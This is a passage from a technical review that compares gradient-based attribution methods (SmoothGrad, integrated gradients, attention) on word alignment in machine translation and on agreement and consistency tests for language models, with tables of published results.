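| Masking one source token at a time | 34.4 | 23.1 | 35.6 |
| Shifted attention | 17.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 |

Plain attention from one layer earlier matched smoothed gradients. Each study trained its own models and used slightly different merging rules, so gaps of one or two points mean little. Other researchers had also selected that layer by its alignment error rate (AER) on the test set, which favours it.

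Shifted attention did much better than either. Chen and colleagues read the attention weights one step after the prediction, when the decoder has received the chosen word as input and the weights can depend on it. They chose the layer without using human alignment links, by finding the pair of layers on which the two translation directions agreed most. The AER was 8.7 to 11.1 points lower than for smoothed gradient·input, and the method needed one forward pass instead of forward and backward passes on 30 noisy copies.

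Their SmoothGrad figures are identical to those of Ding and colleagues in every direction, under both aggregation schemes. They seem to be quoted from the 2019 paper rather than rerun, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm its result. Kobayashi and colleagues also took their SmoothGrad figure from that paper.

Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, because a large weight on a very short vector transfers almost no information. For German to English, this gave an AER of 25.0 at the later step and 41.4 at the prediction step. The smoothed gradient·input of Ding and colleagues scored 36.4 for this direction, between the two. Whether gradients or attention appear to align words better therefore depends on the layer, the step and how the vectors are treated. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022)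 refined the calculation again and lowered AER by at least 2.6 points on average compared with similar attention-based methods on the same 508 German–English pairs.

A more recent comparison includes integrated gradients but uses a different test instead of AER. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, computed attributions from two pretrained Transformer translators, Marian-MT and mBART. They inserted the scores into the attention of a new, untrained translator and measured how closely its output matched the reference translation. The idea is that accurate attributions should help the new model reproduce the old one's translations.

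With scores from Marian-MT, attention was among the most helpful methods, while integrated gradients, gradient·input and the vanilla gradient gave smaller improvements, similar to one another. Gradient SHAP, the only gradient method tested that adds noise to its inputs, was the weakest of them for all three language pairs. The study omits SmoothGrad, and this result doesn't show how it would perform, because Gradient SHAP also draws random baselines and random points on the path. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also converted the gradient methods' vectors to scores with the L2 norm, which discards the sign that made smoothing so effective in 2019. Because the new model receives the scores through its attention, the test may favour scores that already resemble attention. The researchers also found that a separate Transformer could reproduce attention maps more easily than any others, and that the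 maps it reproduced best were also the most helpful.

In that study, multiplying gradients by activations at the encoder's last layer, instead of at the word embeddings, gave the largest improvement of any gradient method, without any averaging. Gradients taken at that layer don't pass back through the encoder, so the result is consistent with the encoder making embedding gradients unreliable. However, each vector at that layer already mixes information from several source words.

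### Human links and the model's own evidence

AER measures plausibility, since annotators link words that translate each other without knowing which words the model used. Their links leave out the target words already written, which the model can also use as evidence. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) studied a German-to-English Transformer and extended SmoothGrad to those words. In one example, "ladies" had a high score for the prediction of "gentlemen", and "thanking" had a high score for "for". Adding noise to the earlier English words also changed the probability of "gentlemen" considerably, which supports the gradient result. A method restricted to source words still has to link "gentlemen" to some German word, and AER doesn't measure whether the model relied mainly on the English, as it did here.

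In their version of SmoothGrad, Ferrando and Costa-jussà set σ for each word to 1 per cent of the length of its embedding, so the noise scales with the embedding. For an embedding of length 1, σ is 0.01, one-fifteenth of the 0.15 used by Ding and colleagues. They average the norms of the noisy gradients, which prevents opposite gradients from cancelling. They report no AER for these scores and no comparison with a single gradient, so they show a use for smoothed scores but do not test the effect of smoothing.

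The results of Chen and colleagues show that alignment quality and faithfulness can differ greatly. Masking source tokens, which directly tests what the prediction depends on, produced worse alignments than smoothed gradients did. Shifted attention produced the best alignments in the table, but it describes the decoder after it has chosen the word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà object that reading attention at that step loses explanatory power, because it no longer shows how the source words influenced the output.

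Ding and colleagues identified three sources of alignment error that their experiment couldn't separate: the model may not have learned the correspondence, the attribution method may fail to recover it, and the correct links may be ambiguous. They suggested benchmarking attribution methods on a task with a clearer right answer, such as subject–verb agreement, instead of alignment.

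## Agreement tests on language models: do smoothed scores pick the right words?

In subject–verb agreement, grammar determines which word should matter, so nobody has to label important words by hand. Ding and Koehn (2021) used agreement in their test and extended it to pronouns, which have to match a person's gender. They adapted the test from *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018).

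### The original test on small recurrent networks

Poerner and colleagues trained four recurrent networks to read a sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb was singular or plural. The networks were an LSTM, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a simpler relative of the LSTM, and a quasi-recurrent version of each. All were small, with 50-dimensional embeddings and hidden states. When a network predicted correctly, a scoring method got a point if it gave the subject the highest score of any word in the sentence. For example, the subject of "encourages" in "the link provided by the editor above encourages" is "link".

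They compared a single gradient with an average of gradients over 50 steps from a zero baseline, but didn't test SmoothGrad. The table shows how often the subject ranked first.

| Network | Norm, single gradient | Norm, path average | Gradient·input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Quasi-recurrent GRU | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
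| Quasi-recurrent LSTM | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

Averaging along the path helped every network under both aggregation schemes, and helped the quasi-recurrent networks most. However, many of the sentences were easy. A rule that always chose the last word before the verb found the subject about two-thirds of the time, more often than gradient·input did on either quasi-recurrent network.

### Cues, attractors and a new final layer

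Ding and Koehn made the test harder by comparing competing nouns. One of their sentences begins "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", and the next word is "are". The plural noun "companies" is a cue because it matches the correct verb. The singular nouns "U.S." and "Europe" are attractors because they could lead the model to choose "is".

If the model predicts a plural, which is the expected case, a method passes when the highest-scoring cue beats the highest-scoring attractor:

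max ψ(cue) > max ψ(attractor)

Here ψ is a word's score. If the model wrongly predicts a singular (the alternative case), the inequality must reverse, on the assumption that an attractor misled the model. A method that always highlighted the grammatical subject would therefore fail the alternative cases.

Attractors mislead current models. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) examined sentences about a slogan on a poster or posters. After a singular subject, a plural attractor made Transformers assign the ungrammatical "were" roughly five times the probability (an estimated 2.4 bits). The effect was much smaller after a plural subject.

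But the choice of verb depends on more than number. After "At the polling station people", the word "station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing", so a high score for "station" could be accurate. A test of number agreement would still count it as an error, because "station" is singular. Ding and Koehn avoided this with their replacement last layer, which predicts only singular or plural for verbs, and masculine or feminine for pronouns. They kept the rest of the network fixed, so the gradient reflects only what the new layer uses to choose the tag.

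The scores therefore explain a slightly different model from the one that predicts words. The new layer may weigh information about grammatical number differently from the original layer. Yin and Neubig's contrastive target avoids this problem because it keeps the original layer.

### Datasets, models and controls

The benchmark has one natural and one artificial dataset for each kind of agreement.

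| Dataset | Material | Agreement | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | Natural sentences | Number | 1,448 |
| Syneval | Sentences built from templates | Number | 6,280 |
| CoNLL | Passages of up to about 512 words | Gender | 586 |
| Winobias | Sentences built from templates | Gender | 1,000 |

The Penn Treebank cases come from 49,168 sentences. Ding and Koehn required at least one attractor not too far before the subject, and excluded verbs that directly follow their subject. Excluding those verbs removes the easy sentences that the last-word rule could solve in the 2018 test.

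The Syneval sentences come from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018), which found that an LSTM handled many constructions poorly and made far more errors than people did. Ding and Koehn kept only constructions with strong attractors, such as "the consultant that loves the parents". Their models predicted the right number in 56 to 60 per cent of these cases, so alternative cases make up more than 40 per cent of the Syneval test.

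For CoNLL, the model predicts the gender of a pronoun from the preceding passage, and the nearest person mentioned always has the other gender. The dataset had no usable gender labels, so Ding and Koehn inferred them from pronouns, titles such as "Mr.", and a program that guesses gender from names. The Winobias sentences come from *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019). "She" and "he" are equally acceptable after a sentence such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because", so Ding and Koehn labelled the feminine pronoun as the expected one. They then tested whether the score favours the noun whose gender matches the model's choice.

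The tests used three language models trained on WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia text: an LSTM with 3 layers and 162 million parameters, a QRNN with 4 layers and 154 million, and a Transformer with 16 layers and 247 million. The Transformer predicted text much better than the other two. Its perplexity was 18, against 38 for the LSTM and 32 for the QRNN, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Differences between the architectures' pass rates may therefore partly reflect how well each model predicts text.

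As a control, random scores pass between 50 and 54 per cent of cases overall. The figure is slightly above half on Penn Treebank because a larger set of nouns is more likely to contain the highest random score. A second control, which always chooses the nearest noun, passes 14 per cent of expected cases and 86 per cent of alternative ones on Syneval. On CoNLL, it passes none of the expected cases and all of the alternative ones because the nearest mention is always an attractor.

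### Pass rates with gradient·input

In their main experiment, Ding and Koehn used gradient·input for all three methods. The figures are the proportion of cases passed, with expected and alternative cases combined.

| Model and method | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, vanilla gradient | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
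| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
| QRNN, vanilla gradient | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
| QRNN, integrated gradients | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
| Transformer, vanilla gradient | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

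Integrated gradients raised the pass rate in all 12 pairs of model and dataset, and SmoothGrad raised it in 11. In those 11, the rate rose for both the expected and the alternative cases. On the LSTM with Penn Treebank, for example, SmoothGrad raised it from 0.484 to 0.805 for the expected cases and from 0.259 to 0.629 for the alternative cases. A simple shift of weight towards nearer or more distant nouns would tend to raise one rate and lower the other.

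The vanilla gradient did worse than random scores on all four LSTM tests and on two of the four QRNN tests, which suggests systematic errors rather than noise. On Winobias, where each sentence has one cue and one attractor, random scores would pass about half the cases, but the QRNN's vanilla gradient passed only 24.2 per cent. It did separate the two nouns, but usually with the wrong sign, so reversing the sign of every score would have passed the other 75.8 per cent, almost as many as SmoothGrad did.

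Ding and Koehn state that both averaging methods consistently beat the vanilla gradient, but the QRNN on CoNLL is an exception. SmoothGrad lowered its pass rate from 0.669 to 0.503, about the same as random scores. The 0.669 is inconsistent with the paper's own breakdown, in which the pass rate was 0.638 for the expected cases (71.2 per cent of the total) and 0.546 for the rest, or about 0.61 overall. Changing 0.546 to 0.746 would give 0.669, so a single mistyped digit may be responsible. The drop is either 11 or 17 points, depending on which figure is right, and both are large compared with the standard error of about 2 points for each rate.

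SmoothGrad was the best method on every Transformer test and on every LSTM test except Penn Treebank, while integrated gradients was best on three of the four QRNN tests. Some margins are small. For the QRNN on Winobias, the two methods differ by only 22 cases in 1,000. The artificial datasets also provide less independent evidence than their size suggests, because many sentences differ only in their nouns. Ding and Koehn identified just 24 sentence templates in Syneval and 254 in Winobias.

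On the long CoNLL passages, the Transformer's best score was 0.956, against 0.799 for the LSTM and 0.737 for the QRNN. Ding and Koehn suspect the gap comes from gradients vanishing in recurrent networks. They reported only one full-size model of each architecture and used the same rule to set the noise level for all three. A different noise level might have helped the QRNN.

### Pass rates with a vector norm

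Ding and Koehn also ran the test with a vector norm. The table shows the pass rates before and after SmoothGrad.

| Model | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.683 → 0.543 | 0.643 → 0.549 | 0.459 → 0.394 | 0.680 → 0.625 |
| QRNN | 0.630 → 0.559 | 0.579 → 0.556 | 0.427 → 0.398 | 0.526 → 0.539 |
| Transformer | 0.604 → 0.592 | 0.671 → 0.654 | 0.507 → 0.529 | 0.481 → 0.437 |

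Smoothing lowered the pass rate in 10 of the 12 pairs. Ding and Koehn call this no significant change, which is fair for most of the Transformer results but not for the LSTM on Penn Treebank, where the rate fell by 14 points.

Without smoothing, the norm beat gradient·input on all four LSTM tests and three of the four QRNN tests, but on only one of the four Transformer tests. Gradient·input won all 12 comparisons when smoothing was added. Smoothing also reversed the ranking of the two schemes in some of the alignment experiments.

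For both recurrent models, smoothing lowered the norm's pass rate on expected cases and raised it on alternative cases in every dataset. On Syneval, the LSTM's smoothed norm passed 27 per cent of expected cases and 96 per cent of alternative ones, so it usually picked the attractor whatever the model had predicted. Expected cases are more common in all eight pairs of recurrent model and dataset, so a shift towards attractors tends to reduce the overall pass rate.

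Weighting the two kinds of case equally removes this effect, because a score that ignored the model's prediction would then average 0.5. With equal weights, smoothing made the norm worse in seven pairs and better in five. The 10-to-2 count therefore exaggerates the harm from smoothing, but neither measure shows a reliable benefit.

The result may also depend on the order of operations. Ding and Koehn say they averaged norms rather than gradients. Poerner and colleagues averaged the gradients along the path and then took the norm, and their norm scores improved on all four networks. The 2021 figures therefore don't rule out a benefit from taking the norm of an averaged gradient.

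### Whether the test favours signed scores

Ding and Koehn left norms out of their main results partly because they considered these unsuitable for the test. An attractor should count against the predicted tag and get a negative score, but a norm can't be negative. This is also a reason to distrust the test for comparing aggregation schemes.

Suppose "companies" adds 1 to the evidence for a plural verb, "Europe" subtracts 3, and the other words supply enough evidence for the model to predict a plural anyway. A signed score passes the test because 1 is greater than −3, but an unsigned score fails because it ranks "Europe" above "companies", even though it gives the correct sizes, 3 and 1.

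Having only two tags makes the problem worse. Their probabilities add up to one, so the gradient of the singular tag's probability is the negative of the plural tag's. Gradient·input therefore changes sign when the explained tag changes, but a norm stays the same. A norm can pass the test only if the most influential noun's number matches the tag that the model chose. Ding and Koehn's released code saves the scores for both tags in every case, so other researchers could check how often each method picks a different noun when the tag changes.

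Signed scores can pass the test without identifying the noun that mattered most. A program could pass every case, expected or alternative, without looking inside the model, by giving +1 to every noun that matches the predicted tag and −1 to every other noun. A gradient method has no such list of nouns and has to recover the signs from the network, so a high pass rate is still informative, but it mainly shows that the method can tell evidence for a tag from evidence against it.

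Many models also default to one grammatical number. Jumelet and colleagues split an LSTM's predictions into contributions from the words and from the network's fixed bias terms. In sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor, the gates' bias terms alone favoured the singular verb 98.8 per cent of the time. Predictions of a plural verb relied on evidence from a plural noun. The model also defaulted to masculine pronouns.

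More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed internal features of Pythia-70M, a small Transformer, that mark a noun as plural, and the model switched to singular verbs. Changing the features for singular nouns had less effect. They got similar results with Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

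When a model defaults to the singular, a singular subject may contribute almost nothing to a singular prediction, while a plural attractor strongly reduces the model's preference for it. An accurate signed score gives the subject about zero and the attractor a negative number, so it ranks the subject higher and passes the test. An equally accurate unsigned score fails because it measures only the size of each contribution and ranks the attractor first.

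This doesn't undermine the main result for smoothing, because the vanilla and smoothed versions of gradient·input both have signs and were scored on the same test. The doubt is about the comparison between gradient·input and norms, on which other tests disagree. The 2018 test required only that the subject rank first, and gradient·input still beat the norm on all four recurrent networks. When the networks predicted the wrong number, Poerner and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked word was a noun of the predicted number. With a single gradient, the norm passed in 9 to 19 per cent of these cases and gradient·input in 34 to 46 per cent. They also attribute the norm's lower scores to its inability to separate evidence for and against a prediction.

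Results for Transformers are more mixed. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used about 29,000 natural sentences and the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The table shows how often the two highest-scoring tokens included part of the subject, counting only correct predictions. All scores use single gradients, and the unsigned score is the better of the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm.

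| Model | Unsigned gradient | Gradient·input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |

The unsigned gradient was far better on BERT and GPT-2, and gradient·input was better on Llama. The order was the same for larger versions of all three models. Arras and colleagues left out SmoothGrad and integrated gradients because they require more computation and users have no known answers for tuning their settings, so these results can't show whether smoothing would have reversed the order on GPT-2.

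Yin and Neubig had earlier found that norms ranked the deciding words lower than gradient·input did on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Their sentences were shorter and covered several kinds of grammar besides subject–verb agreement. They also added up the scores given to the deciding words, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) points out that this measure favours norms because they are always positive. The design of a test can therefore favour either scheme.

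### Words the test ignores

The pass rule covers only nouns marked as cues or attractors, or mentions of people in the gender tests. A method could give its highest score to a comma and still pass. The rule could also miss real evidence. In "the consultant that loves the parents", the verb "loves" shows that "consultant" is singular, so a model could rely on it to choose the next verb. Poerner and colleagues give the example "few if any events in history", where "few" is a reasonable clue to the plural but isn't a noun. They argue that such gaps make the absolute pass rates unreliable but still allow comparisons between methods. Those comparisons are valid only if the gaps affect every method about equally.

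In the natural datasets, the cue doesn't have to be the subject either. Ding and Koehn describe a sentence that opens "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". A smaller Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the highest cue score to "recovery" instead of the subject, "fact". This still passes the test because both nouns are singular. The model may have used the nearer noun and been right for the wrong reason, or all three methods may have made the same mistake.

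## Consistency tests on language models: are smoothed scores faithful?

The agreement tests measure plausibility, because their correct answers come from grammar rather than from the model. Ding and Koehn tested faithfulness separately by checking whether the scores stay the same under changes that shouldn't affect the model's reasoning.

### Two assumptions and two tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that earlier tests of faithfulness relied on a few unstated assumptions. One, which they call the Prediction Assumption, is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two such decisions. Another, the Model Assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two such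 models. They presented these assumptions as the field's working definitions and left open whether they hold.

Ding and Koehn based their test of input consistency on the Prediction Assumption. In their example, the model continues "The nun bought the son a gift because" with "she". Replacing "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy" changes neither the grammar nor the genders, so each position should keep its score. They ran this test only on Syneval and Winobias because safe substitutions are hard to find in natural text. For each template, they compared the first sentence with other sentences from it.

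The model consistency test relies on the Model Assumption and uses distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Each student was as wide as its teacher but had fewer layers: two instead of three for the LSTM, three instead of four for the QRNN, and four instead of 16 for the Transformer. If a student makes its predictions in the same way as its teacher, a faithful method should give both models similar scores for the same text.

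Both tests use the Pearson correlation between two lists of word scores, averaged over all cases. A value of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores, so halving every score in one list doesn't change it. It covers every word of the text, whereas the agreement tests cover only the marked nouns.

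### Correlations before and after averaging

The table gives the correlations for gradient·input when the methods explain the expected tag, such as the correct grammatical number.

| Model and method | Input: Syneval | Input: Winobias | Student: Penn Treebank | Student: Syneval | Student: CoNLL | Student: Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, vanilla gradient | 0.532 | 0.447 | 0.325 | 0.370 | 0.301 | 0.082 |
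| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.481 | 0.560 | 0.242 | 0.453 | 0.190 | 0.071 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.256 | 0.435 |
| QRNN, vanilla gradient | 0.226 | 0.566 | 0.208 | 0.228 | 0.147 | 0.212 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.166 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.144 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| QRNN, integrated gradients | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.259 | 0.316 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Transformer, vanilla gradient | 0.367 | 0.545 | 0.160 | 0.219 | 0.289 | 0.104 |
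| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.604 | 0.775 | 0.584 | 0.598 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.239 | 0.450 | 0.219 | 0.310 |

The study also reports each correlation for the alternative tag, which makes 12 comparisons per architecture. SmoothGrad raised the Transformer's correlation in all 12 and beat integrated gradients every time. It lowered the LSTM's correlation in eight of the 12 and the QRNN's in 11. Integrated gradients helped more evenly, raising the correlation in 10 comparisons for the LSTM, 11 for the QRNN and eight for the Transformer.

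On the recurrent models, plausibility and consistency often moved in opposite directions. SmoothGrad more than tripled the LSTM's pass rate on Syneval, yet input consistency fell from 0.532 to 0.481. It also more than tripled the QRNN's pass rate on Winobias, while input consistency fell from 0.566 to 0.184. The QRNN's vanilla scores were fairly stable but were usually higher for the wrong noun. After smoothing, they were usually higher for the right one, but the scores of the other words varied from sentence to sentence.

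On Winobias, smoothing raised the LSTM's input consistency from 0.447 to 0.560 for the expected tag (feminine) but lowered it to 0.404 for the alternative (masculine). With a single gradient, the two tags must give the same correlation, because switching tags only reverses the sign of every score and rescales it. The methods that average gradients give different figures for the two tags, which suggests that the code differentiates the log-probability. If so, a noisy copy of the input has more weight in a tag's average when the model gives that tag a lower probability. The difference between the tags may therefore come from this weighting or from sampling error, rather than from how the LSTM handles gender.

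Sampling error also puts SmoothGrad at a disadvantage in these tests. If the program draws fresh noise for each text or model, that alone makes the scores differ. For example, if two runs on the same sentence correlated at only 0.5, two sentences whose exact smoothed scores correlate at 0.9 would show a correlation of about 0.45. Integrated gradients avoids this error because it involves no random draws. Correlating repeated runs on the same text would show how much of the QRNN's low consistency comes from using only 30 samples. On CoNLL, the QRNN's smoothed scores had a correlation of 0.010 with the student's and a pass rate close to that of random scores, so sampling error may have overwhelmed them.

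### Depth, size and distillation

Ding and Koehn also trained smaller Transformers with two, four and eight layers, varying the number of attention heads, the embedding size and the width of the other layers. Integrated gradients tended to do better on deeper models. SmoothGrad tended to do better on shallower ones in the number-agreement tests, but depth made little difference to its pass rates on CoNLL. The trends were noisy, and there was no clear pattern for heads or widths. Deeper models also predicted text better, so the effect of depth may partly reflect model quality. In one set of models that differed only in depth, perplexity fell from about 42 with two layers to 31 with eight.

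The main Transformer doesn't fit this trend. It has 16 layers, twice as many as the deepest of the small models, yet SmoothGrad gave more consistent scores than integrated gradients on every test. Someone extrapolating from the small models would probably have chosen the worse method for it. Ding and Koehn therefore advise researchers to test the exact configuration they want to explain.

Distillation changed the QRNN's results greatly, although the student had only one fewer layer and 12 per cent fewer parameters. The table compares each student with its teacher, using the method that gave the student its best input consistency.

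| Model and method | Pass rate, Syneval | Input consistency, Syneval | Input consistency, Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, integrated gradients | – | 0.736 → 0.628 | 0.735 → 0.820 |
| QRNN, integrated gradients | 0.797 → 0.981 | 0.448 → 0.733 | 0.499 → 0.891 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.895 → 0.917 | 0.604 → 0.569 | 0.775 → 0.932 |

The poor scores of the four-layer QRNN therefore can't be an unavoidable result of its architecture. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing a layer from the effect of training on a teacher's outputs, which may give a smoother function. The comparison also makes the QRNN's low model consistency harder to interpret. On Syneval, the integrated gradients scores for the teacher and the student had a correlation of only 0.316. The method may have been unreliable on the teacher, or the student may really use the nouns differently.

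### Stable scores that explain nothing

An explanation method can easily achieve stability by ignoring the model. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) define sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by at most a small distance. They point out that the best explanation by this measure is a constant one, which gives every input the same scores.

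Pearson correlation has the same weakness. It is undefined when every word gets an equal score, but any fixed pattern of unequal scores gives a perfect correlation. A program that scores words by position, 1 for the first, 2 for the second and so on, would get a correlation of 1 in both of Ding and Koehn's consistency tests. It would fail most of the expected cases on Syneval, because it always scores the nearest noun above the others. Ding and Koehn recommend trusting scores only when they do well on both plausibility and consistency, which would rule out this program.

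The earlier rule that gives +1 to nouns matching the tag and −1 to the other marked nouns would pass both kinds of test. Swapping "nun" for "woman" or replacing the teacher with the student doesn't change its scores, as long as the tag stays the same. The rule never uses the model, so even a perfect score on both tests doesn't prove that a method is faithful.

The correlation can also hide the disagreements that matter most. Suppose "because", "nun", "son" and "gift" score 10, 1, −1 and 0 in one sentence, and the same positions score 10, −1, 1 and 0 after the nouns change. The first two nouns have swapped scores, but the correlation is still 0.95 because the large score for "because" dominates it.

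Heavy smoothing could increase consistency for a similarly uninformative reason. As the noise level rises, the averaged gradient depends less on the words, so a word that occurs in both sentences gets nearly the same score in each. This probably does not explain the whole improvement on the Transformer, because SmoothGrad also raised its pass rates for both expected and alternative cases, which would be difficult if the average barely depended on the sentence.

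A study of text classifiers shows why consistency tests need a control. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared models built on BERT, RoBERTa and their distilled versions. They trained each classifier twice, with different random starting values for the layers on top of the pretrained encoder, and measured how much the highest-scoring quarter of words overlapped between the two. The overlap is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of five words that share four score 4/6, or 67 per cent.

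With the L2 norm, the average overlap was 68 per cent for the vanilla gradient, 67 for SmoothGrad and 56 for integrated gradients. Replacing one trained model with a version whose top layers were random gave almost the same figures, at 69, 64 and 50 per cent. Much of the agreement between trained models under these methods thus depended little on what the top layers had learned. Smoothing made almost no difference to consistency even though these models were Transformers, so Ding and Koehn's gains with gradient·input may not carry over to norms or to classifiers.

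### Why image results need not carry over

Ding and Koehn note that their results differ from those of Yeh and colleagues, who found that both kinds of averaging made explanations of image classifiers more stable. For handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced the sensitivity of the plain gradient from 0.86 to 0.23. Yeh and colleagues also proved that a smoothed explanation is never more sensitive than the original explanations around the same input are on average.

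The theorem is compatible with the falling correlations on the recurrent models. It covers small changes to the input, whereas replacing "nun" with "woman" swaps one word's embedding for another's. It also concerns the absolute size of the change in the scores. Halving every score halves the sensitivity but leaves the correlation unchanged, so smoothing can reduce sensitivity just by shrinking the gradients.

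### When the model's reasoning really changes

Low consistency is ambiguous too, because a faithful method should give different scores when the model reaches its predictions differently. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection to consistency tests in general and cites Ding and Koehn's study as one example.

To show that the problem is real without relying on attributions, they built a sentiment classifier in two parts. One part selects about 20 per cent of the words, and the other predicts the label from those words alone, so the selection shows what evidence the prediction uses. They then searched for rewordings that kept the meaning and the predicted label but changed the selection as much as possible. When they changed 10 per cent of the words, the new selection had no overlap with the original for 31.8 per cent of the film-review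 sentences, even when synonyms counted as the same word. When they changed 20 per cent, the figure was 50.5 per cent.

The search looked for the worst cases, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary substitution changes a model's reasoning. Ding and Koehn's substitutions were not adversarial, but their averages appear to include every pair, even those in which the model chose different tags. The Prediction Assumption applies only when both the inputs and the outputs are similar. The LSTM chose the right number in only about 60 per cent of the Syneval cases, so pairs with different tags may be common. Ju and colleagues suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions, and restricting the average to pairs with matching tags would be another simple improvement.

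The student models raise a similar doubt. The Transformer student had a perplexity of 25, compared with 18 for its teacher and 29 for a model of the same size trained without distillation. Distillation had brought the student closer to its teacher, but it still predicted text differently. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students in image classification can make very different predictions from their teachers even when they have the capacity to match them exactly. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with its teacher.

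Students can also produce outputs similar to their teachers' through different internal mechanisms. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared how GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, a student with half as many layers, continue number sequences. One of the teacher's attention heads detects repeated items, but the student had no counterpart to it and relied more heavily on fewer components. The paper reports similar restructuring in BERT and in the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

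How much of a model's behaviour survives distillation depends on the task. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested the same two models on sentences in which one named person gives something to another. GPT-2 preferred the recipient's name 94.8 per cent of the time, but DistilGPT-2 did so only 35.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They suggest, without testing it, that DistilGPT-2 favours the name that occurs twice. If so, a faithful method should give the two models different word scores, and a test of model consistency would give that method a lower score for doing so.

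On a task that requires a later year to follow an earlier one, accuracy fell only from 94.0 to 87.3 per cent. The student made the comparison in layer 4 rather than the teacher's layer 9 (counting from 0), with a very similar attention pattern. A move like this needn't change which input words matter, so restructuring inside a student doesn't always invalidate the test. Comparing how the two models respond to the same word changes would give more direct evidence of whether they use the same words.

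### Consistency and the definition of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg said that the Prediction Assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since one counterexample can refute a method but proof could require checking the whole input space. An average correlation gives the kind of graded result they preferred to a strict verdict, but it measures only how stable the scores are. A later survey, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), nevertheless treats higher consistency on both of Ding and Koehn's tests as greater faithfulness.

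Other recent work is more cautious. Madsen and colleagues object to tests that examine a substitute for the model of interest, an objection that also applies to distilled students. Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers have measured faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because conclusions vary between tasks and models.

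*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes a definition with two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of changing the input, within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for those changes. Neither condition mentions stability. The position-scoring program would fail the first condition despite its perfect consistency.

Yeh and colleagues had already combined the two ideas by measuring infidelity alongside sensitivity. For a change I to the input x, and scores Φ(x) for the model's output f, infidelity is the average of

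(I · Φ(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The first term is the change that the scores predict, and the bracket contains the actual change. In the experiment on handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced sensitivity and lowered infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84, so the scores became more stable without becoming less accurate. Ding and Koehn's correlations do not test the scores against the model's output, so the Transformer's gains are evidence that its scores are more stable, but only indirect evidence that they are more faithful.

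## Results on text classifiers and large language models

The largest language model in Ding and Koehn's tests had 247 million parameters. Later studies computed averaged gradients for classifiers built on BERT and for language models with one to eight billion parameters. These studies measured success in different ways, from agreement with human ratings to a model's accuracy after an intervention, so the size of a gain in one study is a poor guide to its size in another.

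### Entities and sentiment in BERT classifiers

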